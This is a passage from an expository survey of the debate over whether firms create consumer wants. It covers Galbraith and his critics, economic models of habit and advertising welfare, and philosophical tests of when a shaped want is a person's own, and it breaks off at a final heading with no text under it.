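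This management covers much more than advertising. Firms design products, change models and choose packaging to create selling points. They first try to build a base of loyal customers who buy without much thought. When sales slip, a firm tries new campaigns, designs or products until something works. Its rivals then respond, and each large firm ends up with a fairly reliable share of the market. Firms that can't afford to keep up, such as the car makers Packard and Studebaker, disappear.

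Galbraith thought this also changed the standard theory of how people spend their money. In that theory, a household gets the most from its income when the last dollar it spends on each good brings the same satisfaction:

marginal utility of cars ÷ price of cars = marginal utility of housing ÷ price of housing

If the last dollar spent on cars brings less satisfaction than the last dollar spent on housing, the household should spend less on cars and more on housing until the two are equal. Galbraith pointed out that General Motors can also make them equal by changing its selling strategy so that people want cars more. The equality is then no longer evidence that the household has arranged its spending around its own wants.

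Galbraith claimed less than his critics often assumed. Outside the large corporations, the accepted sequence still held. Even in the corporations' own markets, consumers could refuse to be persuaded and force firms to adapt, so the two sequences existed together "in the manner of a reversible chemical reaction". The management of demand worked on the mass of buyers, and any determined individual could escape it.

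Galbraith also did not think that sellers invent people's motives from nothing. Dunn and Anderson (2006), in *J.K. Galbraith's challenge to the accepted sequence*, distinguish between amplifying a need and altering it. On their reading, people already want to feel successful, healthy or equal to their neighbours, and the firm attaches its product to such a need, whether or not the product does much to meet it. This is more plausible than the claim that advertisers implant wants at will, and it allows human wants a larger role as causes. The seller may define success as owning a new car, but it relies on people's existing wish for success.

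The weakness of the revised sequence is that Galbraith showed mainly why firms would want to control demand. Dunn and Anderson report the common criticism that having a strong incentive to manage consumers, and a great deal of money to do it with, does not prove that firms succeed. They reply that failures do not refute Galbraith either, since he never said that firms always succeed. Both points are correct, so whether firms do control demand remains an open question.

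Critics regularly cited the Edsel, a car that Ford launched with great publicity in the late 1950s and that sold poorly. Galbraith conceded that this showed demand management to be imperfect, but said the Edsel was famous because such failures were so exceptional. One car cannot settle the matter. A better test would compare the failure rate of large firms' new products with the rate expected if the firms had no control over demand, but Galbraith did not attempt this.

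Even that test would run into a problem with his definition, which counted changes to the product as part of managing demand. Suppose a car company finds that its sales are falling, redesigns the car and wins its customers back. Galbraith would say the firm had managed its customers, but on the textbook account the customers had made the firm give them what they wanted. He opened his chapter with a magazine report that the drug and toiletries company Bristol-Myers began with extensive consumer testing and only then asked its laboratories for a product to match. The report fits either account. Telling them apart would require knowing whether the firm had changed the product to suit its customers or changed the customers' minds about the product. Market research was of limited help. Dunn and Anderson quote Galbraith's 1973 remark that much of it was imprecise and that some of its judgements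 were "subjective, random or fraudulent".

Galbraith also wrote that advertising as a whole, besides selling particular brands, provides endless propaganda for goods in general. Without it, he argued, people in a rich country might lose interest in acquiring more things once they had enough, and would then spend and work less reliably. This extends his argument from shopping to labour, because people who always need more money will keep working. Competition between brands is a weaker reply to this claim than to the rest of his case.

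### Solow and Galbraith in *The Public Interest*

Robert Solow, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reviewed *The New Industrial State* critically in the journal *The Public Interest* in 1967, and Galbraith replied in the same issue. The British economist Robin Marris then took Galbraith's side, and Solow answered him in *The truth further refined* (1968). Hayek's quarrel with Galbraith had been between left and right, but Solow described himself in his answer to Marris as "politically biased in favor of Galbraith".

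A blog essay, *the sovereign and the sovereign consumer* (2012), quotes the main passages. Solow thought that much advertising almost certainly only cancels other advertising. Otherwise, he argued, the cigarette and detergent industries could expand their sales until consumers could carry no more debt. He also thought that advertising must have less effect on broader choices. A campaign may persuade a smoker to switch brands, but it must be harder to get her to buy cigarettes instead of beer, and much harder still to change how she divides her income among food, clothing, cars and housing.

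If Solow was right, firms have some influence over which brands people buy but little over the general pattern of spending. An economist could then largely ignore advertising when explaining why a country builds so many cars. However, his point about cigarettes and detergents refutes only the claim that firms have unlimited power. Advertising might raise an industry's sales by a tenth even if it could not double them. The blog essay adds that Solow treated consumers' capacity for debt as an outer limit, whereas lenders later advertised debt itself.

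Galbraith had already answered, in his book, the view that rival sellers' advertising cancels out and is wasted. He argued that if advertising can shift demand between the sellers of one product, it must also shift demand between products, and so bring more revenue to everyone who advertises. Even a company that made every car in the country would have to advertise, because people might otherwise travel some other way or spend their money on something else.

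The case of the single car maker is persuasive, but it doesn't justify the general inference. A buyer gives up very little by switching between two nearly identical brands of soap, but she gives up a lot if she spends her housing money on soap. Advertising could therefore easily affect which brand she buys and hardly affect how she divides her money between soap and housing. Advertisers also can't all gain at each other's expense. If the makers of cars, furniture and clothes all advertise equally well, each may end up with the same share of spending that it would have had without advertising.

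Sellers can all gain from advertising only if households spend more in total, by saving less or working more. Solow's argument that advertisements cancel each other out is weaker here, because most advertising encourages spending. Banks advertise savings accounts, but hardly anyone pays to advertise a shorter working week. Galbraith's strongest claim is therefore the one about demand for goods in general, though neither he nor Solow had good measurements in 1967 of how much advertising affects it.

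In his rejoinder in the journal, as the blog essay quotes it, Galbraith said that Solow's work belonged within a "highly specific frame". In this frame, wants originate with the individual, the market passes them on to firms, and the best society is the one that best supplies them. Economists could argue about models and measurements within the frame, but this was "a quarrel among friends". Galbraith thought his book met hostility because denying that wants originate with the individual threatened all of that work at once.

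It is a fair description of how most economists then worked, but it does not answer Solow. Economists may have professional reasons to dislike a claim that is also false. Solow's arguments about advertisements cancelling each other out and about broad categories of spending also do not depend on people originating their own wants. A person could learn all her wants from her parents and neighbours, and car advertisements might still do little more than move her from one make to another.

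### A later defence, as an argument for redistribution

In *Contrived desires, affluence, and welfare*, Alexander Douglas (2016) interprets the dependence effect in a way that survives the objections of Hayek and Rothbard. He connects it with an older argument by the British economist Arthur Pigou that moving money from rich people to poor people raises total welfare, because an extra pound does more for a poor person. The standard objection is that nobody can prove this, because no observation shows how one person's satisfaction compares with another's.

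Douglas argues that the dependence effect makes it unnecessary to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Suppose a rich man spends his last thousand pounds entirely on satisfying wants that production contrived for him, and he would have been just as well off with neither the wants nor the goods. Society can then give the money to someone who needs it, and in the long run the rich man loses nothing that matters. Douglas thinks this was Galbraith's main proposal in *The Affluent Society*, even though Galbraith said he favoured more public spending rather than redistribution as such.

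This ingenious repair gives the argument a clear use. It requires only that a good part of rich people's spending goes on wants they would be no worse off without, not that all learned wants are worthless. But a real tax would also take money that rich people would have spent on things they value for good reasons, and then someone has to compare their loss with the poor person's gain after all. Douglas calls this a quibble because he thinks it barely possible that the rich person's loss would be greater. He is probably right, but that judgment is itself a comparison between two people's satisfactions. The repair also relies on the claim that satisfying a contrived want brings no net benefit, which may be false for a rich man who spends his last thousand pounds on first editions of Trollope.

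## Economic models of wants that change, 1970s to 1990s

Galbraith and Hayek had argued about wants that production creates without using formal models. From about 1970, economists modeled such wants and so had to specify what changes when a person starts wanting something new. Some let tastes change, but then struggled to say whether people were better off. Others kept tastes fixed and explained new purchases by changes in knowledge, skill or prices.

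### Habits, and institutions that form people

In the simplest models, people change their own tastes by consuming. The American economist Robert Pollak, in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions* (1970), supposed that a household treats some amount of each good as necessary and gets satisfaction only from what it has beyond that. The necessary amount depends on past consumption:

necessary amount now = fixed minimum + (strength of habit × amount consumed last period)

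If coffee gets cheaper, a family drinks somewhat more of it this month. By next month the family needs more coffee than before, so it buys more again, until the increases die out. A price cut therefore has a bigger effect after a year than after a week. Households in Pollak's model do not anticipate this, because they choose what suits them now without considering how it will change their later wants.

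Habit also makes it hard to say whether the family is better off. A tea drinker may prefer tea now but would prefer coffee after a month of drinking it. The German economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker, in *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971), looked for a ranking that would hold once habits had settled. In his ranking, one way of living is better in the long run than another if a person can move to it from the other by small steps, each of which she prefers given her tastes at the time. With two goods, and under his assumptions about habit, this ranking is consistent.

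Pollak later showed that with more goods such a ranking exists only in special cases. He also argued that the ranking describes where demand ends up and can't be used to judge welfare. He was right about welfare, since a smoker can work up to forty cigarettes a day in small steps, wanting each increase, and then wish she had never started.

In the early 1970s Herbert Gintis, another American economist, extended the problem from goods to institutions. He argued that people's welfare depends on what they can do and enjoy as well as on what they own, and that work, schooling and community life shape both these capacities and people's wants. Anyone who ranks institutions by how well they satisfy wants is therefore using a measure that the institutions change. For example, one town might have long hours and high pay, while another has short hours and lower pay, and its people spend their evenings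 in clubs and choirs. If the people of each town have grown to prefer their own way of life, each group will say its own town is better.

The argument resembles Frank Knight's of 1923. But if people in both towns preferred the shorter hours, we could still rank the towns by their wants, whatever had formed those wants. Gintis gave a good reason to doubt that every pair of institutions can be ranked this way, but people shaped by different institutions may agree on how to rank some of them.

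### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, treated tastes as unchanging. The Latin title means that there is no disputing about tastes, and people usually take it as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement comes down to taste. The two Chicago economists instead took it to mean that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. In their view, an economist who explains new behaviour by new tastes has given up too early and should look for a hidden change in prices or incomes.

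They could find such changes because they treated the household as a producer. People combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as music appreciation. These products have no market price, but they cost the household something to make, and that cost can change while tastes stay the same.

Alfred Marshall, the leading British economist of the late nineteenth century, noticed that the more good music a man hears, the stronger his taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker argued instead that the listener has built up "consumption capital", the skill to get more out of each hour of listening. Appreciation now takes him less time, so he consumes more of it, much as he would buy more bread if it became cheaper.

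Heroin works the other way in their account. The user wants euphoria, but each dose reduces his capacity to produce it later. Euphoria becomes more expensive, so he ends up with less of it. If he is not very sensitive to its cost, though, he takes more and more heroin to make up for the lost capacity. In the model, a tax on a harmfully addictive good should mainly take money from addicts without reducing their use much, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good should mainly reduce its use.

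Stigler and Becker explained the pull of tradition in a similar way. When an economy develops, young people usually change their behaviour more than old people do. Stigler and Becker thought the old might have the same tastes as the young, but more skills suited to the old way of life and fewer years to benefit from learning new ones. A common alternative explanation is that new things attract the young.

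For advertising, which they discussed in direct opposition to Galbraith, they offered a simple formula:

amount of the commodity = g(A) × amount of the product

Here A is the amount of advertising, and g(A) is how much of the commodity a buyer believes she gets from each unit of the product. Suppose the commodity is prestige and a necklace that provides one unit of it sells for $100. If advertising raises g from 1 to 1.25 while furs, large cars and elaborate parties still provide prestige at $100 a unit, the jeweller can charge $125 for the same necklace, even though the buyer wants prestige exactly as much as before.

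The formula leaves open whether she gets what she pays for. Stigler and Becker wrote that the household may believe "correctly or incorrectly" that the advertised product gives it more. If the belief is false, she has overpaid by $25, even though her tastes have not changed.

They conceded that nobody could prove their thesis directly, and asked economists to judge it by its results. But nobody can observe units of prestige or euphoria. Bagwell's (2003) survey, *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, notes that the predictions of such models often depend on assumptions about unobservable quantities. An economist with enough freedom to choose those assumptions can redescribe almost any change of taste as a change of skill.

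Even if the redescription is right, it gives little support to the view that wants arise independently of society. In the model, schooling helps build the skill that makes good music easier to enjoy. A child whose school taught her to enjoy Mozart will buy different records from one whose school did not, whether or not an economist calls the difference a taste. Becker (1996), in *Accounting for Tastes*, later allowed for this by treating social influences, along with past experience, as a stock of capital that affects what people choose.

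### Advertising as part of what people consume

In *A Simple Theory of Advertising as a Good or Bad* (1993), Becker and Murphy also kept underlying tastes fixed but treated the advertisement itself as something people consume. It is a complement to the product, meaning that having more of one makes the other worth more, as with tennis rackets and balls. An advertisement that links running shoes with champions makes the shoes worth more to someone who has seen it.

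The advertisement can increase her demand for the shoes whether or not she likes it. It is a good if she would pay to see it, and a bad if someone has to compensate her for watching, as television companies do with free programmes.

In *becker and murphy on advertising*, the economist John Quiggin (2006) accepted the framework but drew a more negative conclusion. He agreed that, for the intended customer, shoes that make the wearer feel like a basketball star are better than shoes that just cover the feet. But an advertisement that makes people discontented with the shoes they already own also raises the value of the new pair to them, so it too counts as a complement. Since viewers generally have to be compensated for watching advertisements, he concluded that most advertising is a bad.

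That test does not show how much advertising works by making people discontented, because people would also want to be paid to sit through a dull but useful announcement. Some people also see advertisements without being paid, such as Bagwell's example of people in the street who cannot avoid an objectionable advertisement on a passing city bus.

Quiggin's case shows that it matters little whether tastes are fixed. A campaign can leave a person's tastes unchanged, spoil her enjoyment of what she has, and then sell her the remedy. Galbraith had complained about something very close to this.

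### Tastes before or after the advertisement

If an advertisement does change someone's tastes, an economist must decide whether to use the old tastes or the new ones to judge if that person is better off. In 1928, the economist Dorothea Braithwaite used the old ones. By that standard, advertising leads people to pay more for things than they are worth to them. But a campaign's defenders can ask why only the old tastes should count.

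In 1978, Dixit and Norman's *Advertising And Welfare* showed how to avoid the choice, at least for a small increase in advertising that raises the price. In an invented example, a woman would pay up to $40 for a bottle of perfume priced at $30. After an advertising campaign, she would pay up to $50, and the price has risen to $35.

| Tastes used to judge | Her gain at the old price | Her gain at the new price | Change |
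|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | $10 | $5 | −$5 |
| After the campaign | $20 | $15 | −$5 |

She loses $5 by either standard, because she would have bought the scent anyway and now pays more for it. The standards disagree about new customers. A man who would have paid $28 before the campaign and would pay $36 after it now buys a bottle for $35. He loses $7 by his earlier tastes and gains $1 by his later ones. But Dixit and Norman reasoned that a small campaign brings in few such people, who are close to indifferent about buying, so their gains and losses hardly matter.

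What remains is the money that existing customers hand over. For a small campaign by a single seller, this gives:

change in total welfare ≈ change in profit − (units already sold × rise in price)

Suppose the firm sells 1,000 bottles and a small advertising campaign raises the price by 10 cents a bottle. Existing customers then pay $100 more. If the firm's profit rises by $60 after the cost of the campaign, the firm and its customers together are $40 worse off. Dixit and Norman concluded that firms advertise too much, even judging by the tastes that advertising creates, and that the case is stronger still where several firms compete.

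The result is clever but depends on the price rising, and Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether advertising raises prices. Shapiro (1980) found another gap when there is more than one consumer. An advertisement may reach someone who would otherwise have bought nothing and make her willing to pay $60 for a $35 bottle. Judged by her later tastes, she gains $25. New customers are therefore not always close to indifferent, and the gains that Dixit and Norman left out may be large.

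Other critics objected to judging the situations before and after the campaign by one fixed set of tastes. They wanted to compare the woman's satisfaction before and after, each judged by her tastes at the time. Before the campaign, she would have paid $40 for her scent and the price was $30, so she gained $10. She now gains $15, so on this comparison the campaign has left her $5 better off. Bagwell shows that by this method a monopolist may well advertise too little, because it cannot charge customers for all the enjoyment its advertising adds.

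This method treats the extra $10 she would pay as extra enjoyment. That is reasonable if the advertisement told her truthfully that the scent lasts all day. But what a person will pay measures how much better off she is with the scent than without it, and an advertisement can widen that gap by making her ashamed to go without. She would then pay more but be no happier with the bottle than before, and the method would still count the extra $10 as a gain. An economist cannot tell the two cases apart from her purchases alone.

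### How markets form people

Samuel Bowles, who often worked with Gintis, studied how economic institutions, rather than advertising or emulation, shape people's traits. In *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998), he reviewed evidence from economics, psychology and anthropology. He counted values and habits as preferences, along with tastes. Because an institution can change what people do just by changing their incentives, he set a demanding test, under which a preference has changed only if people carry the new preference into other situations.

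Many striking experiments fail this test. In one set, Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues gave one player $10 to divide with another. Players offered less when they had earned their position in a quiz and the instructions described the game as an exchange, making it feel more like a market. Bowles read results like these as evidence that market settings bring out selfish behaviour people were already capable of. The results do not show that markets make people permanently selfish. *Endogenous Social Preferences* (Carpenter 2005) describes a later experiment that went a little further, finding that competition encouraged opportunism and that the market institution itself also reduced participants' regard for others.

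Payment can also weaken a motive people already have. In a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, only some were offered money. Among people who had shown strong motivation by giving blood before, those offered money were substantially less likely to donate. Among the less motivated, the offer had a positive effect that was not statistically significant. Bowles warned against reading this as a case against markets, because punishment and close supervision seem to have similar effects.

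Bowles's best evidence comes from studies of work. Over three decades, Melvin Kohn and his collaborators studied employees in several countries, including men in the United States, Japan and Poland. Those who directed their own work also valued self-direction more in their leisure and in bringing up their children. Independent people might choose independent jobs, so the researchers used data that followed people over time to separate the two effects. They found that people's traits affected their jobs and that jobs also affected people's traits. In Sweden, Robert Karasek followed workers between 1968 and 1974, when many employers were redesigning jobs. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics. The result was significant in eight of nine groups. These traits carry over from one part of life to another, as Bowles's test requires.

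Schools may prepare people for such jobs. Two parallel studies found that supervisors judging employees and teachers grading students both rewarded people whose peers called them dependable and punctual, and that neither favoured the creative and independent. The studies were small, and Bowles noted that they do not show whether schools produce the traits they reward.

He thought people acquire most preferences much as they acquire an accent, usually without anyone intending it. In his model, people copy what is common as well as what benefits them, so a trait can persist even though its holders do worse than others. He also cited research from the 1950s on brands of food and soap, which found that personal contact led people to switch considerably more than advertising did. This is much better evidence that society forms wants than that sellers manufacture them.

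Bowles admitted that few of the effects he described had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic. He argued more firmly that, if the effects are real, the way people come by their wants is a public matter, because one person's wants affect other people, as a smoker's do. But economists who acted on that would have to favour some wants over others, which they had long avoided.

### Wants and supply adjusting to each other

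*A theory of markets, institutions, and endogenous preferences* builds a full market model in which institutions and wants influence each other. In this model, people's attitudes to risk depend on the market risks they have faced. The following example uses simple arithmetic and invented numbers to show the main consequence.

Let p be the size of car people want and s the size firms make, both on a scale from 0 (the smallest) to 100 (the largest). In each period, p moves a fraction a of the way towards s, because people get used to what they see on the road. At the same time, s moves a fraction b of the way towards p, because firms respond to what people want. Writing p0 and s0 for the starting points, both settle at

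(b·p0 + a·s0) / (a + b)

The values of p and s settle unless a and b are both 0, in which case neither value changes, or both 1, in which case the values swap every period. Suppose people start by wanting the smallest cars and firms start by making the largest, so p0 = 0 and s0 = 100. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, p rises to 10 and s falls to 70 after one period. After two periods they are at 16 and 52, and both eventually settle at 25.

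| a (wants follow supply) | b (supply follows wants) | Both settle at | Weight of people's starting want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | about 67 | about 33% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

When a = 0, firms end up making exactly what people wanted at the start, which is full consumer sovereignty over what firms produce. When b = 0, people end up wanting whatever firms already made, which is full manufacture. In between, human influence is a matter of degree. If people had started at 20 instead of 0, the cars would have ended up 15 points higher with a = 0.1 and nearly 7 points higher even with a = 0.6, where wants give way easily.

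The model does not include anyone's intentions. The fraction a could be high because car makers run skilful campaigns, or because neighbours copy one another without any plan. The model also cannot show whether a change is welcome. In every row of the table p and s end up equal, so people finish with the cars they want. But a driver at 67 may have discovered that she loves a roomy car, or she may have bought one only because small cars had come to feel unsafe among so many large ones.

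## When a want shaped by others is still one's own: philosophy since the 1970s

Hayek pointed out that people learn nearly all their wants from others, so the objection needs a test that separates harmful shaping from ordinary upbringing. Philosophers have proposed several tests since the 1970s, but each has trouble with some cases.

### Power over what people want

In the 1960s, political scientists studied power mainly by looking at who won when groups openly disagreed. Critics added that powerful groups also keep awkward issues off the agenda. The political theorist Steven Lukes (2005) thought both approaches missed a deeper kind of power. In *Power*, an enlarged edition of his short 1974 book, he argued that if people can be led to want what suits the powerful, there is no conflict to observe. He called shaping people's wants in this way "the supreme exercise of power", and thought it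 could happen through the mass media and upbringing without anyone intending it.

Since upbringing shapes everyone, Lukes had to say when such shaping counts as power. He said that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests. But an observer cannot infer those interests from wants that A has shaped. Lukes therefore defined B's real interests as what B would choose with some independence, above all independence from A's power. Claims about what B would have chosen in other circumstances need indirect evidence.

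Lukes's main example was a study of air pollution by the political scientist Matthew Crenson. Gary, Indiana, and its neighbour East Chicago were equally polluted and had similar populations, but East Chicago introduced controls in 1949 and Gary only in 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, while East Chicago had several steel companies. US Steel seldom opposed controls openly. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing. Lukes argued that people would rather not be poisoned, so Gary's long inaction was a sign of the company's power and not of contentment.

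That is plausible, but it does not show that US Steel changed what anyone wanted. Residents may have wanted clean air all along but thought it hopeless to ask or feared for their jobs. Lukes himself placed the study on the border between keeping issues off the agenda and shaping wants. He also noted that most of Crenson's correlations, which came from a wider comparison of cities, were rather low.

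Lukes suggested watching what people do when they get a chance to escape their position. Over the centuries, many members of India's lowest castes converted to religions that preached equality, though outsiders often supposed that they accepted their place. In 1956 there was a mass conversion to Buddhism.

Ted Benton objected in 1981 that an outside observer still has to decide which conditions make a choice free enough to reveal someone's real interests. A woman may escape one person's power but remain under someone else's, and with a completely different upbringing she might not be the same person. Lukes later answered that there is no single correct list of real interests, and that what counts as one depends on what a researcher is trying to explain. His answer is candid, but it means that two people who disagree about whether a society has served its members well can start from different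 lists.

The political scientist James Scott doubted that the powerful had shaped people's wants nearly as much as such theories suppose. By Lukes's account, Scott argued that slaves, serfs and peasants mostly pretended to accept their position, because open defiance was dangerous, and resisted in ways their masters could not easily see. He rejected both the thick theory, that these people believed in the values used to justify their treatment, and the thin theory, that they merely thought it inevitable. Slave and peasant uprisings were frequent and almost always failed, and Scott observed that if the rebels misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful about it.

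Lukes replied that this evidence comes from societies ruled by open force, where people have the most reason to pretend. Where force is less visible, more consent may be genuine, and the same person can pretend about some things and believe others. He cites the economist Amartya Sen's discussion of a survey from the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Only 2.5% of widows said that they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 48.5% of widowers, although women were significantly more deprived in health and nutrition. Sen took this as quiet acceptance of deprivation. The figures also fit Scott's approach, which suggests that the widows may have felt ill but seen no point in saying so.

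If Scott is right, people's wants are more their own than Lukes feared. But wants that people are afraid to voice do less to drive society.

### The fox and the grapes

In *Sour grapes*, an essay from 1982, and in the book of the same name (1983; 2016 online edition), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster studied people who adjust their wants to fit what is available. He called such wants adaptive preferences. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and declares them sour. Anyone who judges a society only by how well it satisfies wants would have to say that the fox loses nothing by going without, even though he stopped wanting the grapes only because he could not have them.

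Learning can look similar. A farm labourer may move to the city reluctantly and then come to prefer it. If he has learned what city life offers, he should still prefer it after going back to the farm. If he has just got used to the city, a spell on the farm should bring back his old preference.

People can also change their wants on purpose, as the Stoics and Buddhists advised. A woman who misses a promotion might set out to enjoy the free time her present job leaves her. Elster called this character planning and did not think it made her any less autonomous, or in charge of her own wants. She knows what she is doing and why, whereas the fox's wants change without his knowledge, to relieve a frustration he may not notice. According to Elster, planners also try to value what they have, while people who adapt tend to belittle what they cannot have and often lower their hopes further than they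 need to. But he thought that in most cases only a want's history can show which process produced it.

Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argued that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with coherent preferences. The fox presumably still likes sweet fruit, so his low opinion of these grapes does not fit his other tastes.

Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to argue against Lukes. Resignation may suit a ruler, but Elster thought people usually resign themselves because it makes their own lives more bearable, and that rulers who deliberately tried to produce resignation would fail. Lukes answered that Elster had given no good reason why manipulation could not produce it, and that power can shape wants without anyone intending it. He cited John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1869 that men had used "the whole force of education" to make women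 value submission. The two explanations can work together. A girl whose teachers praise obedience, and who has no way of earning her own living, may come to value submission both because she was taught to and because it makes her dependence easier to bear.

Elster offered one practical check. If a person is free to do something, and knows that she is equally free not to, a lack of alternatives cannot explain why she wants to do it. Many wants in rich countries pass this check, so they are not adaptive. A shopper who can choose among forty pairs of running shoes, or buy none, is not just settling for what she can get. But the check does not show whether an advertisement made her want the shoes. Elster admitted that he could list many ways a want can fail to be a person's own, but had no general test for when a want is her own.

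### Three tests of ownership

The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin thought that whether a want is a person's own depends on what she thinks of it. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, describes one of Frankfurt's examples, an addict who craves a drug but does not want the craving to move him to act. The craving is a first-order want, and his wish to be free of it is a second-order want, or a want about a want. On the endorsement test, a want is a person's own if she approves of it at this higher level. If a woman's parents taught her to love the sea and she is glad that she does, her love of the sea passes the test.

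But someone can ask whether her approval is her own. If it needs approval at a third level, and that approval needs approval at a fourth, the process never ends. If it needs no further approval, anyone who can instil a want might also instil the approval of it.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has learned from childhood that a wife should obey her husband. She does not want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. By the endorsement test, her obedience is her own and her reluctance is not, but the reverse seems more likely.

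John Christman, in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), started from the fact that nobody is self-made and looked at how a want arose. Aylsworth, in *Autonomy and Manipulation*, gives his three conditions. A want is a person's own if:

1. she did not resist the process that produced it when she attended to that process, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
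3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

This history test can handle a manipulator who instils both a want and approval of it, since most people would object if they learned of the plot. It does worse with a boy who fights his piano lessons every week but loves to play at thirty. He resisted the process, so the first condition, read literally, implies that his love of the piano is not his own. Christman later made more use of the idea that a person should not be alienated from her wants, a condition the pianist would easily meet. Quante (2012) examines this idea in *Autonomous by default*.

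The obedient wife is a harder case for Christman's test. In *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), he extended the test to values and character traits, so it should cover her belief in obedience. But she may look back on her upbringing and calmly approve of it. To deny that this belief is her own, Christman has to say that her upbringing inhibited her reflection. Every upbringing affects how people reflect, so he still needs a way to tell which of these effects are harmful.

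Alfred Mele, who debated these questions with Christman, put more weight on how a person is influenced. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he imagined Ann, a philosopher who has become very hard-working through her own efforts, and Beth, a more easygoing colleague. Brainwashers secretly give Ann's values to Beth overnight. Both women now care about the same things and approve of caring about them, but Beth's new values are not her own, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacity to judge and control what she values. For the values not to count as Beth's own, Mele's full account also required that she cannot in practice get rid of them and did not arrange the change herself.

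The bypass test gives the right answer about Beth without relying on what she would say if she found out. It is harder to apply to a cult that raises a child from birth, because the child has no judgement yet for the cult to bypass. A defender can add that adults must not stunt a child's judgement as it develops, but this condition again requires a standard for good upbringing.

The test can also be too strict, because many harmless wants, such as a hungry person's desire for food, arise without any judgement. Colburn therefore objected only to covert influence, where the real explanation of a want would no longer explain it if the person knew about it. The fox cannot go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that he believes it only because they are out of reach. Hunger is not covert in this sense, because people can know that it is why they want food and still want it.

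### One advertised want

In Aylsworth's example, an advertisement makes viewers want Coca-Cola by linking it to youthful high spirits without their noticing. Suppose two people acquire this want and both are happy to have it. If they learned how the advertisement worked, one would laugh and the other would be annoyed. The table shows whether the want is each person's own under each test, using the simple form of the bypass test.

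| Test | The drinker who would laugh | The drinker who would be annoyed |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement: does she approve of the want? | Own | Own |
| History: would she accept how it arose? | Own | Not own |
| Bypass: did her judgement have a part in it? | Not own | Not own |

The same advertisement and purchase thus give three different patterns of answers. On Mele's full account, the want would probably not count as alien for either drinker, since most people can give up a brand of cola without much trouble. An advertisement for a soft drink rarely changes what a person lives by, as brainwashing does.

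### Arrington, Crisp and the advertisers

Philosophers of business had already argued about such cases. Robert Arrington defended advertising in 1982, and Roger Crisp attacked his defence in 1987. According to Aylsworth, they disagreed about whether advertising leaves people with wants of their own, whether it lets them choose rationally and freely, and whether it controls them.

Arrington applied the endorsement test to advertising. He said he fully accepted most of the wants that advertisements gave him, and often bought the same product again "without regret or remorse". Crisp replied that many people also have a strong second-order want not to be manipulated without their knowledge, so a want produced by hidden manipulation conflicts with that second-order want, however much they like the product.

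Arrington's evidence is weak, because habit also brings customers back without regret. Crisp's reply is better, but it changes the result by adding a second-order want about how wants should arise. In effect, he moved from endorsement towards the history test. The drinker who would laugh at the cola advertisement also may not have that want.

Crisp also argued that persuasive advertising prevents rational and free choice, since people cannot weigh reasons that are hidden from them. In his example, a woman says she buys Pongo Peach cosmetics to look good, but really buys them because advertisements have linked the brand to her unconscious desire for adventure. Crisp pointed out that this link would look ridiculous if stated openly. That may be true of Pongo Peach, but many people know that car advertisements appeal to their desire for adventure and enjoy them anyway. A buyer with one hidden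 motive can also still weigh price and quality, so Crisp overstated his case when he wrote that such advertising removes "the very conditions of choice".

Arrington thought that an advertiser controls a buyer only by ensuring that every condition necessary for the purchase is met. He thought no advertiser does this, because advertisers do not, for example, make the buyer of a drink thirsty. Crisp replied by imagining an evil genius who uses mind control to make a man dance a jig, exploiting a desire the man already has. The genius clearly controls the man without supplying everything the dance required. Crisp was right that partial influence can amount to control, but his case does not show that advertising has anything like that much influence.

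He also used the story of a cinema that flashed ice cream advertisements on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. Aylsworth points out that the experiment behind the story, which is usually told about soda and popcorn, was a hoax and that nobody has replicated its claimed results. The example can still illustrate covert influence, but it isn't evidence that sellers have such influence.

Some later critics thought both men had focused too narrowly. Richard Lippke argued in 1989 that advertising promotes a whole consumer way of life, so it is no surprise that people who have absorbed it approve of their particular wants. Andrew Sneddon added in 2001 that advertising narrows people's sense of how else they might live. Anne Cunningham replied that, by Sneddon's standard, a Catholic who stopped questioning her faith would not be autonomous either. Aylsworth thinks this is unfair to Sneddon,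 who may require only that people be able to question their way of life.

Aylsworth thinks critics have focused too much on the method. He imagines Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and asks a hypnotist to help by whatever means work. The hypnotist bypasses her judgement by playing on an unconscious fear, and she quits. On the views of Crisp and several later critics, the hypnotist has wronged her, which is hard to believe. Aylsworth also mentions a court case in which tobacco companies defeated a requirement to put pictures on cigarette packets. The judges objected that the pictures were meant to provoke a strong emotional response rather than to inform people.

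Using Christman's test, Aylsworth concludes that most persuasive advertising is at fault because advertisers don't consider what consumers would endorse on reflection. Samantha's hypnotist served an aim she had chosen, by means she accepted. An advertiser who wants only to sell cola usually does neither, and Aylsworth thinks most consumers would not accept profit as a good reason for manipulating their wants. He seems to have identified the right fault, but his verdict depends on what consumers would accept, and he offers no survey of that. Many might object to an advertisement that frightened them about their health but forgive one that made them laugh, even if both were made for profit.

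### The tests and the three versions of the objection

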